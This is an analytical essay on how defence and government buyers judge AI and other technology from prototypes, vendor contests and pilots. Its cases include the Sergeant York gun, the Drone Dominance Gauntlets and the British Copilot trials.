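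The section does not define success. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* guide, the Pentagon requires the responsible approving official to decide in writing whether a project succeeded. The official can find that the project met its key technical goals, satisfied the success measures in the agreement, or achieved a "particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production.

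Allowing for unexpected results is sensible up to a point. Suppose our vehicle finder misses its target of finding nine vehicles in ten but is excellent at spotting damaged bridges. The Army might reasonably want it for that. But an official who searches a project's results for something favourable is picking the best of many results, as a buyer does with 20 vendors. If a weak product has a 10% chance of looking impressive by luck on each of ten independent measures, it has a 65% chance of looking impressive on at least one. The official could guard against this by testing the bridge-spotting again on new video before declaring success.

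Section 4022 also does not require an operational test before a production award. An agency can write one into the prototype agreement as a measure of success, and the guide for Tradewinds buyers recommends stating in advance what the prototype must achieve. Other laws can still require testing, such as the one requiring operational tests of the largest programmes, because section 4022 governs how the Pentagon may contract and does not exempt systems from those laws. If neither the agreement nor another law requires a test, the approving official can legally rely on a demonstration.

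### A $950 million award after a $2.4 million prototype

GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) settled the best-known dispute over these rules, which concerned cloud computing. After an accident damaged some of its servers in January 2017, the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, wanted to transfer its software to a commercial cloud. Much of the software was too old to transfer automatically. The Pentagon's innovation unit advertised for 12 days that March, in an announcement that combined the command's needs with those of two other organisations. It received 21 proposals, and officials invited five companies to demonstrate their products. Four did, and two advanced to the next stage, including REAN Cloud.

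In May 2017 the Army, which handled the contracting, gave REAN a six-month prototype agreement worth $2.4 million to convert and move up to six applications. In August it added work on moving "enclaves", or whole groups of applications, which raised the value to about $9 million. The command declared in November that REAN had done what the agreement required, although the work on enclaves was still going on. On 1 February 2018 the Army signed a production agreement with a ceiling of $950 million, nearly 400 times the value of the original prototype agreement. The Transportation Command had estimated the cost at about $117 million. Other parts of the Pentagon could order through the agreement as well. (The public notice gave the value as $950,000, by mistake.)

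Oracle, a rival, protested the agreement. It had not submitted a proposal in 2017, but said it would have if the announcement had accurately described what the Army wanted. By March the Pentagon had cut the agreement's ceiling to $65 million and restricted its use to the Transportation Command. GAO upheld the protest in May and recommended that the Army end the agreement.

GAO accepted that the project qualified as a prototype. Commercial technology can qualify if the purpose is to show that it works for the Pentagon, and nobody could name a Pentagon office that had already automated such a move. The Army lost on two other grounds. The law then required the prototype agreement to provide for any production award, and this one did not. The project was also incomplete, because the Army had made the enclaves part of it and they were unfinished. The Army replied that it was buying only what REAN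 had finished, but GAO read "the prototype project" to mean the whole project.

The demonstration, which moved six applications, could have supported the $950 million agreement if the Army had written a production clause into the prototype agreement and waited for the enclaves to be finished. GAO did not need to decide whether the demonstration was enough evidence for an agreement of that size.

Since then, Congress and the Pentagon have loosened both requirements. In 2022 Congress allowed follow-on awards without competition even if the request for proposals had not mentioned them. The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), a proposed rule, recommends planning for production in advance but does not require explicit notice. In 2024 Congress added that a follow-on award can be a separate award made "with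 respect to" the prototype agreement, which seems to weaken the earlier requirement that the agreement itself provide for one.

In November 2018, six months after the decision, the Pentagon issued guidance on what counts as completion. According to DAU's summary, officials may declare success before a project ends and put the useful parts into production while other parts continue. The Army had just lost with a similar argument. Congress has kept the words "successfully completed", so a company could still protest if an agency interpreted them too loosely.

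### How many prototypes lead to production

The Pentagon's commitments through other transaction agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Of the 2024 total, over $16 billion was for prototypes and about $2 billion for production.

More prototype spending may lead to production than the figure of one dollar in eight suggests, because production usually comes years after the prototype and the Pentagon often pays for it through a standard contract instead. The Pentagon can't say how many prototypes led to production, because it doesn't systematically record which standard contracts came from them. It tried to count these contracts by hand for its 2023 report to Congress and listed 48, but GAO checked the list and found that only seven had been identified correctly. Officials said the errors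 arose because they had left a data field out of their request to contracting offices. They agreed to set up a proper tracking system, as GAO recommended.

Without that record, nobody can check whether the demonstrations that officials call successful predict useful products. Even a complete record would only partly answer the question, because a production contract is also the buyer's decision and does not prove that the product works in the field.

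GAO also followed 18 major weapon projects that used prototype agreements. The sample came from three groups of Army and space programmes, so it can't represent all such projects, but the results suggest that large weapons rarely go directly from prototype to production. Only two of the 18 planned to use the follow-on authority. Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for more development and testing before production. Two satellite projects planned to put the prototypes themselves into service, and four had no settled plan.

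One of those four was an Army howitzer. The prototype's new turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing, which helped lead the Army to cancel the project. A demonstration of a single shot would not have revealed the problem.

Officials returned to standard contracts partly because these give the government a clearer view of a company's costs and a stronger right to end the work. Big weapons also need factories, spare parts and maintenance plans, which a prototype project seldom provides. Some Army officials wanted production agreements, but their leaders told them the projects were too expensive for that kind of agreement.

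Most of these reasons apply less to AI software. Officials told GAO that a small project, such as a software prototype, can meet the conditions for a follow-on award more easily than a large weapon can. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made other transaction agreements and similar flexible methods the default for programmes on the software pathway. AI products are therefore among the most likely to go directly from a successful prototype to wide use.

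The FoRGED Act, a bill that GAO discusses, would have allowed some production agreements without a prototype project. Contracting officials thought this might attract more companies, but warned that nobody would have tested whether the key technology was adequate. As of September 2026, section 4022 still required a completed prototype for a follow-on award without competition.

### The Army's headset

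The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is an extreme case of production coming before adequate testing. Microsoft adapted this augmented-reality headset from a commercial product. It displays information over a soldier's view and is meant to help soldiers understand their surroundings and find targets. After a prototype project that began in 2018, the Army signed a ten-year production agreement in March 2021 worth up to $21.9 billion.

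The Army had asked soldiers what they thought throughout the prototype project. But the Pentagon's inspector general warned in April 2022 that the programme had never defined what level of soldier acceptance would be enough, and that the Army could waste up to the full $21.9 billion on a headset soldiers would not want to use. The main operational test took place later that spring, more than a year after the production award. The operational test office found that many of the soldiers suffered headaches, nausea or eyestrain. A short demonstration could easily miss such effects, which may appear only after hours of wear.

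The $21.9 billion was a ceiling, and the Army could order headsets in batches and stop. It later reduced the programme, and by April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, or 6% of the original maximum. That is still a lot of money for a product that GAO says had hardware and software problems and delays.

In 2025 Anduril, a defence technology company, took over the work from Microsoft, and the Army reopened the competition for a new version. That September, more than four years after the production award, the Army hired Anduril and another company, Rivet, to develop new prototypes.

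### The Army's new command software

Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's project to replace many separate command systems with shared data and software. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril a prototype agreement worth nearly $100 million to equip the 4th Infantry Division. Anduril's partners on the team include Palantir and Microsoft.

In a 5 September memo, which Breaking Defense and Reuters reported in October, the Army's chief technology officer rated an early version "very high risk". According to the memo, the Army could not control which users saw which data, monitor what they did, or confirm that the software was secure. Some of the applications had not been through the Army's security checks.

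The Army's chief information officer replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing weaknesses, and the Army said it had already dealt with the most serious ones. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. The system was still a prototype, and one of the best reasons to build a prototype is to find such faults before production.

Security staff found these problems by examining the software, and an audience watching a demonstration probably would not have noticed them. A commander who sees the system pass a target to an artillery battery in seconds learns that the link works, but not whether an intruder is reading the data. Security has to be tested separately, and neither the Tradewinds rating nor the two conditions for a follow-on award without competition require such tests.

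### New companies, speed and small first commitments

Supporters of these routes argue that the ordinary rules keep good technology out. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* lists attracting nontraditional contractors as one potential benefit. A software company may lack an accounting system that meets federal standards and have little reason to build one for a single sale. Tradewinds reports that 88% of its awards in fiscal 2024 went to nontraditional companies, and that it brought 221 new entrants to the department in 2025.

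About 94% of the money for other transaction agreements from 2021 to 2024 went to those in which a nontraditional company played a significant part, but GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't know how much of it those companies received. In most of the 18 weapon projects, the lead contractor was an established firm such as Lockheed Martin or Raytheon. The nontraditional companies usually worked as subcontractors, although officials said that some supplied essential expertise, for example in laser optics.

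The routes can also save time. Officials on one of the weapon projects said they saved at least three months by hearing proposals in person instead of reading them. Others said internal reviews were at least two months shorter than for a standard contract. But awards in GAO's sample took from one to 16 months, and the Pentagon's guide says these agreements are not always faster, because the two sides may have to negotiate every term.

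The strongest argument for starting with a small prototype contract seems to be that the Pentagon can learn whether a company can do the work before spending much. The Transportation Command risked only $2.4 million at first to find out whether REAN could move its software, and a traditional programme might have spent more than that on writing the specification.

This protection lasts only as long as later commitments also depend on evidence. The Army lost much of it with REAN, when the deal grew from $2.4 million to a ceiling of $950 million in under nine months. The Army kept more of this protection with a ground-based air-defence weapon that GAO describes. It signed three prototype agreements in 2018 and 2019 to meet an urgent need, and fielded the first vehicles in 2021. It then bought the remaining vehicles under a standard contract, which gave it the usual cost protections.

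## Competitive trials between vendors

A competitive trial stops vendors from choosing the tasks or leaving out their bad runs. The comparison can also remain useful despite some problems that would make a single score misleading. If haze makes trucks hard to see during a trial of five companies' vehicle-detection systems, it handicaps all five, so officers can still learn which is best.

Buyers who run a competitive trial may not learn whether the best product is good enough to use, because one vendor will win even if every product is inadequate. The winner's score is also partly luck, as with the top scorer among 20 interceptor vendors, and the tasks may leave out whatever would make the product fail in a war.

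### The Sergeant York

The M247 Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had two radar-directed 40 mm guns on an existing tank chassis. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for $4.04 billion, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), and wanted the first in service six and a half years after the programme began in 1977. To save time, it had Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics build competing prototypes with very little supervision. Each company had to use proven parts and meet 12 firm requirements, but could give up any of 43 others to cut costs, and Ford left out night vision.

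The "shoot-off" between the two prototypes ran from June to November 1980. They were so unfinished that the Army cancelled a preliminary 30-day demonstration, and both showed numerous faults during the contest. In May 1981 the Army chose Ford.

That choice is still controversial. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, cites a Pentagon report that General Dynamics shot down 15 helicopters and Ford only eight. Russell Phillips' *An Ineffective System* mentions accusations that Ford won by lobbying. Neither is a strong source, and GAO said it was not questioning the Army's preference for Ford.

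The Army's more serious mistake was to treat the contest as evidence that the winner was nearly ready. In January 1980, GAO had recommended that the Army develop both prototypes further before choosing, and pointed out that durability tests would come only after the choice. The Pentagon replied that both guns would probably do about equally well in those tests, so the results would not affect the competition. That was a reasonable argument about which gun to choose, but the Army still needed the results to decide whether either gun was reliable enough to buy.

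Ford's contract gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices. Each option depended on a calendar date rather than on the gun passing any test. The contest had produced good prices, and officials were reluctant to lose them by waiting. In January 1982 the Army finished testing whether Ford had corrected the faults found in the shoot-off, and the results did not show that it had corrected them all.

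The next month, American and British officers and members of Congress watched a demonstration of the prototype at Fort Bliss. According to Gnomon Chronicles' *M247 Sergeant York (nonfiction)*, an online article, the guns began aiming at the reviewing stands as soon as the computer came on. If the story is accurate, it should have worried the Army, because even weak products usually get through a rehearsed demonstration. The Army still exercised its first option in May, for 50 guns, and later exercised its second, for 96.

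Testing continued while Ford built the guns. Connor (1984), testifying to the Senate for GAO, described a durability test in which the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles, but fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles, partly because the gun kept breaking down. In the summer of 1984 the Secretary of Defense ordered a further test under conditions closer to combat. It lasted five days, used three guns and lacked fully trained troops, established tactics and spare parts. GAO called the results inconclusive.

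Two longer tests in 1985 had very different results. In the developmental test, the gun met 141 of the 163 specifications the Army checked. In the operational test, crews used it to protect a ground force from aircraft in simulated combat. The gun was ready for use at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%, and the Army's test agency estimated that counting delays such as waiting for spare parts would reduce this to 33%. Helicopters stayed beyond the gun's range and inflicted heavy losses on the troops it was protecting. The Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress had created in 1983, concluded that the gun was only a marginal improvement over existing weapons.

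Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. "The system didn't work well enough," he said (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The first two options alone had target prices of $789 million, and press accounts usually put the total spent at about $1.8 billion. The final tests, which cost $54 million according to Time, prevented the Army from spending the further $3 billion it had planned.

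The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System in a similar way to the Sergeant York gun, with a competition and early production, and had it in service about six years after the programme began. The gun's failure therefore doesn't show that contests are a bad way to choose weapons. GAO suggests that the rocket system did better partly because its launcher was simpler, since it needed no radar and did not have to hit moving targets. The Army had also scheduled another operational test before full production, which the original plan for the Sergeant York did not include.

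### The Lightweight Fighter

The F-16 is the best-known success of a competition between prototypes. In 1972 the US Air Force hired General Dynamics and Northrop to each build two small, agile fighters. Pilots flew General Dynamics' YF-16 about 330 times and Northrop's YF-17 about 290 times, mostly in 1974. The Air Force chose the YF-16 in January 1975 because it accelerated and turned better, had a longer range and would cost less to operate. It also used the same engine as the Air Force's larger F-15.

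The trial was mainly meant to establish how well the two designs flew, which could be measured by flying prototypes. An aircraft that turns tightly over a test range will turn about as tightly over a battlefield. Tests on a range are much less useful for predicting whether a gun's radar will find a helicopter whose pilot is trying to hide. The performance of many AI products is similarly hard to predict, because they must recognise things in surroundings that an enemy can change.

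After the fly-off, the Air Force knew which design to develop but not whether the finished fighter would work in combat. General Dynamics gave the F-16 a larger wing and a combat radar, and test pilots flew new development aircraft before squadrons began using the fighter around 1980.

The US Navy considered the same two designs but preferred the losing YF-17 because it wanted two engines and an aircraft that engineers could more easily adapt to carriers. It had the YF-17 developed into the F/A-18. A contest's result applies to one buyer's needs, so another service that copies the purchase may get the wrong product.

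### AI in air combat

DARPA held the final AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams had written software to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat with guns. On the first day the programs fought opponents that the organisers had built, and on the second they fought one another. The best four then went into a knockout round. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final. Its program then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot, who flew in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset.

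The simulation gave the software its opponent's exact position and motion. A real aircraft has to estimate these from radar and other sensors, which have blind spots and make errors. The pilot had only the view through the headset. Heron's program also made aggressive head-on attacks, which training rules forbid for human pilots because they risk collision. By the formula for unbroken runs, five wins give a lower bound of 55% on the program's success rate, and that bound applies only to this pilot in this simulator. Still, the result showed that software could learn to outfly a skilled pilot under these conditions, which many people had doubted.

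Engineers next put such software in a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. AI software first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew close combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they did not have to during the dogfights.

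These flights added real aerodynamics, control delays, and safety limits that the software had to obey. They did little to test sensing, because the X-62A had no radar at the time. Officials declined to say who had won, so outsiders can't use the flights to judge how well the software fights.

In June 2026 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force wants more than 150 of these jets by the end of the decade, and that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme. The X-62A dogfights may have made officials more willing to trust software with an aircraft, but they were poor evidence for this purchase, because the X-62A is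 a different aircraft and a close gunfight requires different skills from escorting a fighter and launching missiles for it.

The missile launches came only after the production contracts. Anduril's aircraft fired a missile in July and General Atomics' fired one in November, both at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. The tests showed that each aircraft could launch a missile safely at least once, but not whether the missile would destroy a real aircraft. Both designs were due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December. An Air Force spokesperson would not discuss the test plans or desired outcomes beforehand, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the aircraft met a standard the Air Force had set in advance.

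### The Drone Dominance Gauntlets

Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion Pentagon programme, links contests to purchases much more directly. The Pentagon plans four contests, called "Gauntlets", about six months apart, and intends to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. Companies that rank higher receive larger orders. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes the drones as "artificial intelligence-enabled", although companies can enter drones that a soldier steers by hand. Other Pentagon projects, such as Swarm Forge, also use repeated competition to find useful AI.

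| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Fort Benning, Georgia, February–March 2026 | Fort Carson, Colorado, late summer 2026 |
| Selection of finalists | On paper, from hundreds of applications | By a flying qualifier with 49 companies, then a delivery test |
| Finalists | 25 companies | 19 companies with 23 platforms |
| Sorties | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Tasks | A 10 km attack run, urban attacks by day and night, and optional live fire | Long-range strikes, and close combat in confined places |
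| Training for operators | Two hours | Four days, according to the plan |
| Orders | About 30,000 drones from 11 companies | About 60,000 drones from the top companies in two categories |

In the long-range task of Gauntlet I, operators flew towards a net 10 km away, passing checkpoints under pine trees that happened to weaken the radio signal. In the urban task, they had to fly a drone into a building and hit a target one room deep. Zoldi reports in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that about 60 soldiers, marines and special operations troops flew the drones and then answered questions about each one. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, said that the answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with all the other data.

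Officials combined results from the two kinds of mission, the operators' opinions and an estimate of production capacity into a score out of 100, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. The British company Skycutter scored 99.3, about 12 points more than second-placed Neros, from California. Skycutter's drone, developed with a Ukrainian firm, could receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, as Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026) explains. Trees and jamming cannot block such a link.

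DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that officials called the ranking a snapshot of how the invited companies performed on these missions, "not a statement about the best drones in the industry". They noted that a capable drone could score poorly if soldiers found it hard to use.

The number of attempts was also small for a ranking that decided the size of orders. If 800 sorties were spread evenly over 25 companies and four kinds of mission, each company would get eight attempts at each kind. Two equally good drones, each with a 60% chance of success per attempt, would finish at least two successes apart about 44% of the time after eight attempts each. Metz acknowledged that the weather and differences between operators added noise. Skycutter's lead was probably too large to explain by chance alone, but chance may well have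 decided some places lower in the ranking, where orders ranged from 3,000 drones down to 1,500.

The contest did not predict deliveries very well either. The companies were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that by 25 August, more than five months after the contest, the programme's website listed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order as delivered. (Officials generally give the total order as 30,000.) Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause of the delays was a shortage of parts that met US rules against Chinese components. Skycutter, which had received high marks for production, had delivered drones, but the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted any.

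For Gauntlet II, officials tested production directly by requiring each company remaining after a qualifier in Michigan to deliver 120 drones with their equipment at least two weeks before the final. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* says a late or incomplete delivery meant disqualification. Meeting that deadline is better evidence of production capacity than an estimate, although a company that can build 120 drones on time may still struggle to build 8,000.

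The drones also seem to have improved. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, quotes officials saying that all 11 long-range platforms reached 15 km. In Gauntlet I, only 24% of the drones had completed the central task of reaching 10 km, yet the Pentagon placed orders with the 11 best-performing companies. It did so partly to build up an American drone industry, and buying imperfect drones may make sense for that purpose. An officer at an industry event described the attitude as being happy with "the 60 percent solution".

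Perennial Autonomy won the long-range category of Gauntlet II. Neros won the close-combat category and placed third in the long-range one. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026).

Because the Gauntlets repeat, they offer some evidence about how stable the rankings are. Neros did well both times. Skycutter fell from first overall to fourth at long range and did not make the close-combat leaderboard. Auterion, Griffon and Ascent had won orders in March but missed both leaderboards in September, while Swarm Defense Technologies and XTEND went from no order to the top five. Some of this movement may be luck, but the results can't show how much, because the tasks and some of the drones had also changed.

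The Gauntlets score the drone, its radio, its controls and its operator together, so even a high score does not show how well the drone's AI works. Neros says its winning drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, and Metz said many successful attacks in Gauntlet I used some form of automatic guidance in the final approach. Testers could measure what the AI contributes by flying the same drone with the automatic guidance on for half the attempts and off for the rest.

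### Falcon Peak

US Northern Command, which defends North America, runs a series of counter-drone exercises called Falcon Peak. During the month-long exercise in September 2026, companies showed their products at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and other places near the Mexican border. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, used the results to decide what to buy.

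*How AI agents are informing JIATF-401's procurement plans after Falcon Peak* (Vincent, 2026) reports that JIATF-401's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, had already promised, "We're going to buy some equipment coming out of Falcon Peak." He called this the contract made with industry and expected decisions in "days, not weeks". Companies had spent their own time and money to attend, and he wanted to reward those that did well.

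The task force's promise to buy helps attract good companies, which may stop attending contests that never lead to sales. But it pressures officials to buy the best product there even if none is good enough. The task force could keep its promise safely by setting a minimum performance for each type of product before the exercise, and buying only small quantities of anything that falls short, for further testing.

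The most useful change was a set of common test standards, which the Pentagon published earlier in 2026. Ross said that testers had since measured every product against the same criteria. Without such standards, one team might measure the distance at which a radar first detects a drone, while another team measures the distance at which a different radar can track one steadily. The tracking distance is usually shorter, so the second radar could look worse even if it were better.

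The task force stores the results in what it calls a "tech arsenal", where AI agents compare the products. As an example, Ross said he could ask in plain English for a radar that detects small drones between one and four kilometres away and costs no more than $15,000, and request a ranking of everything the Pentagon has tested in the last ten years. He also said that the system is "only as good as the data that goes into it". Most of those ten years came before the common standards, so the agents may produce a neat table that compares measurements of different things, or of products that faced different drones in different weather.

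An official can check the agents' work by having an analyst recalculate a few of the rankings from the original measurements, especially where two products are close. The agents could still save a lot of time, and a mistake in a table is easier to find than one in an officer's general impression of a month of demonstrations.

On 29 September the task force and the Army announced ten counter-drone awards, but it isn't clear whether Falcon Peak influenced any of them. Williams (2026), in *Army awards counterdrone contracts worth more than $4B*, reports that their total value could rise to $7 billion. The government had committed only $50 million by then, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026), and the rest depended on funding from Congress. Officials therefore still had time to test the products further before spending most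 of the money.

Northcom's earlier counter-drone demonstrations were not held in cities, but Vincent (2026), in *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*, describes plans for an urban one. Buildings block radar and radio signals, and a missed shot or a falling drone can hurt people below, so a product that wins a trial in the Arizona desert could be a poor choice for protecting a stadium.

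### What makes a contest informative

Common measures are most useful when the buyer also decides before the test how to analyse them. The Army only partly did this when it tested the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985. It had planned to call the gun effective if it reduced losses to air attack by 27 to 36% compared with the older Vulcan gun. One Army centre worried that the 51 valid trials were too few, so it gave more weight to over 1,200 individual chances to engage aircraft and concluded that the gun was ineffective. Another Army agency left out some trials because it judged that the aircraft in them posed no threat, and found that the gun met the criteria. Both choices might be defensible, but each group chose after the test, when the results could influence its choice.

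The buyer also needs enough attempts to tell the entrants apart. If one drone succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, about 30 attempts per drone give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 70% and 60%, the same chance requires about 350 attempts per drone. A short contest can therefore remove weak products, but it can't reliably rank several good ones. When the leaders are close, the buyer could give them similar orders or retest only them.

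An active opponent matters because an enemy will look for the product's weaknesses, as the helicopter crews did when they stayed out of the Sergeant York's range. For Gauntlet II, officials planned to have Task Force 401 play the enemy, using jamming and satellite navigation interference. But rules on radio emissions limit jamming at American ranges, since it could disturb aircraft and civilian communications. Contest organisers should report how strong the jamming was, so that buyers don't assume a drone that survived it would survive a real enemy's jamming.

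Soldiers flew the drones in the finals of the Gauntlets because the Pentagon needed to know what ordinary soldiers could do with them, and results from a company's own pilots show only what experts can do. Metz also wanted less experienced pilots in the second Gauntlet. Short training can underrate a drone that takes a week to learn but is excellent afterwards, though the buyer could test for this by letting some operators practise longer.

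Finally, someone must keep the data and report it honestly. Connor found that the Army, in its summary for Congress, said only that the Sergeant York's durability test had included fewer events than planned, and not that the gun had covered less than a tenth of the distance. The full records of the 1985 operational test survived after the gun was cancelled, and Babbitt, Muckler and Seven (1989) used them to study how crews had worked with it.

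## Pilots and usage figures

A pilot can show whether a product suits the staff's own work, which a competitive trial on set tasks seldom can. But nobody has marked the right answers for that work beforehand, so managers often measure what is easy to count, such as how many people logged in.

### Five things to measure

Managers can judge a pilot by uptake, satisfaction, time saved, quality of work or mission results. An army or agency cares most about mission results, such as targets correctly identified or benefit claims correctly paid.

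| Measure | Usual source | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | The supplier's usage logs | People also use tools because they are new or because a superior told them to |
| Satisfaction | A survey | People may like a tool whose mistakes they don't notice |
| Time saved | Staff estimates | Nobody timed the same work without the tool |
| Quality of work | Experts who mark samples without knowing who used the tool | Marking is slow, and the samples may be untypical |
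| Mission results | A comparison of units with and without the tool | Many other things affect results, so the pilot has to be large |

Uptake, satisfaction and time saved are popular measures because the software records usage and one survey can cover the other two. They are the weakest evidence, since all three can look good even if the work does not improve.

People who volunteer for a pilot tend to differ from their colleagues. Suppose the volunteers for an AI writing tool already finish a report in four hours, because they are quick with software, while other staff take five. Even if the tool does nothing, a manager who compares the two groups afterwards will conclude that it saves an hour per report. The manager could avoid this mistake by randomly choosing half the volunteers to wait three months for the tool and comparing the two halves during that time.

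Without a comparison group, the manager can't separate the tool's effect from other changes, such as a quiet month. Asking staff how much time the tool saved doesn't solve this, because they have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. They may also overstate the savings if they want to keep the tool.

A pilot can also make a tool hard to drop before anyone has decided to adopt it. After a year, staff may have built their templates around the tool and moved their files into it. Stopping then costs money and annoys people, and the supplier knows this when it sets the next price.

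### Microsoft Copilot in the British government

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that uses large language models for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising meetings inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in 12 British government organisations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looks more closely at one of the 12.

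| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October–December 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to staff picked at random |
| Main evidence | A survey near the end, with 7,115 responses | One-week diaries from 300 people, covering about 1,400 tasks |
| Comparison with non-users | None | Set tasks for 11 people, and interviews with six non-users |
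| Satisfaction | 7.7 out of 10 | 72% satisfied or very satisfied |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved per drafting task to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |

The 26-minute figure comes from a single survey question. Respondents picked a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

About 36% of licence holders answered the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas Microsoft's dashboard showed that roughly 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't answer had saved no time, the average saving would be about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't answer.

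The trial's adoption rate of about 80% is also weak evidence of regular use, since one use in 30 days was enough to count. The Department for Business and Trade measured use over shorter periods and found that 64% of its licence holders used Copilot in an average week and 30% on an average working day. The average user took little more than one action per working day.

In their diaries, the department's staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. Analysts then counted the time as lost if nobody used the output, or if the person did the task only because they had Copilot. This changed some of the results a great deal:

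| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustments may be too strict, since an extra brainstorm can still be useful. But without them, an employee who spends half an hour making an unnecessary picture can report saving an hour and a half.

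The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, and an analyst marked the results blind. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and took under 13 minutes on average, compared with more than 41 for the others. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown time savings for data analysis. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were worse. With only 11 people, differences in skill could explain any of these results. Still, this was the only part of either trial that measured both speed and quality with and without the tool.

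Volunteers were no more satisfied than randomly chosen staff, which suggests that including volunteers did not distort the satisfaction figures much. But only about 54 of the randomly chosen staff returned usable diaries, and those who found Copilot useless may not have returned theirs.

Neither trial showed that the government got more done. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people had spent the time they saved. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Some of its staff said they used the time saved for more strategic work, and others said they used it for a walk at lunchtime.

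The 26-minute figure received more publicity than these doubts. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, saying that AI tools "are saving civil servants time every day". Microsoft's *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI* advertises the figure under the heading "Independent Evaluation". The Government Digital Service is independent of Microsoft, but it ran the trial as part of a government effort to increase the use of AI.

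A third study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), had a much larger comparison group. It compares survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimates an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is better evidence than the 26-minute figure, but the department warns that it did not allocate licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial and relied on self-reports from staff.

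In April 2025, the month after that trial ended, the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot with fewer features. The evaluation, which it published nine months later, did not cover the free version. The Department for Business and Trade was still assessing whether the paid licences were good value when it published its own report in August 2025.

### Almost free for US agencies

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. Anthropic offered its model, Claude, at the same price, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. The next month Microsoft offered a free year of Copilot to agencies that already had its top government licence.

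An agency needs little evidence to accept OpenAI's offer of a year of ChatGPT for $1, but it does need evidence to decide whether to continue when the offer ends. For agencies that accepted immediately, the year ended in August 2026. By then their staff were used to ChatGPT, and a year at $1 could not have shown whether it was worth the normal price.

The evidence may not have to be very good, though. Suppose a licence costs $300 a year and an hour of an employee's time costs the agency $60. The licence then pays for itself if it saves five hours a year, or about 80 seconds per working day. A sceptic could divide the British estimates by ten and still find that plausible. This assumes that staff do something useful with the time and that the tool's mistakes do little harm, which is usually true of mistakes in emails but not of mistakes in choosing targets.

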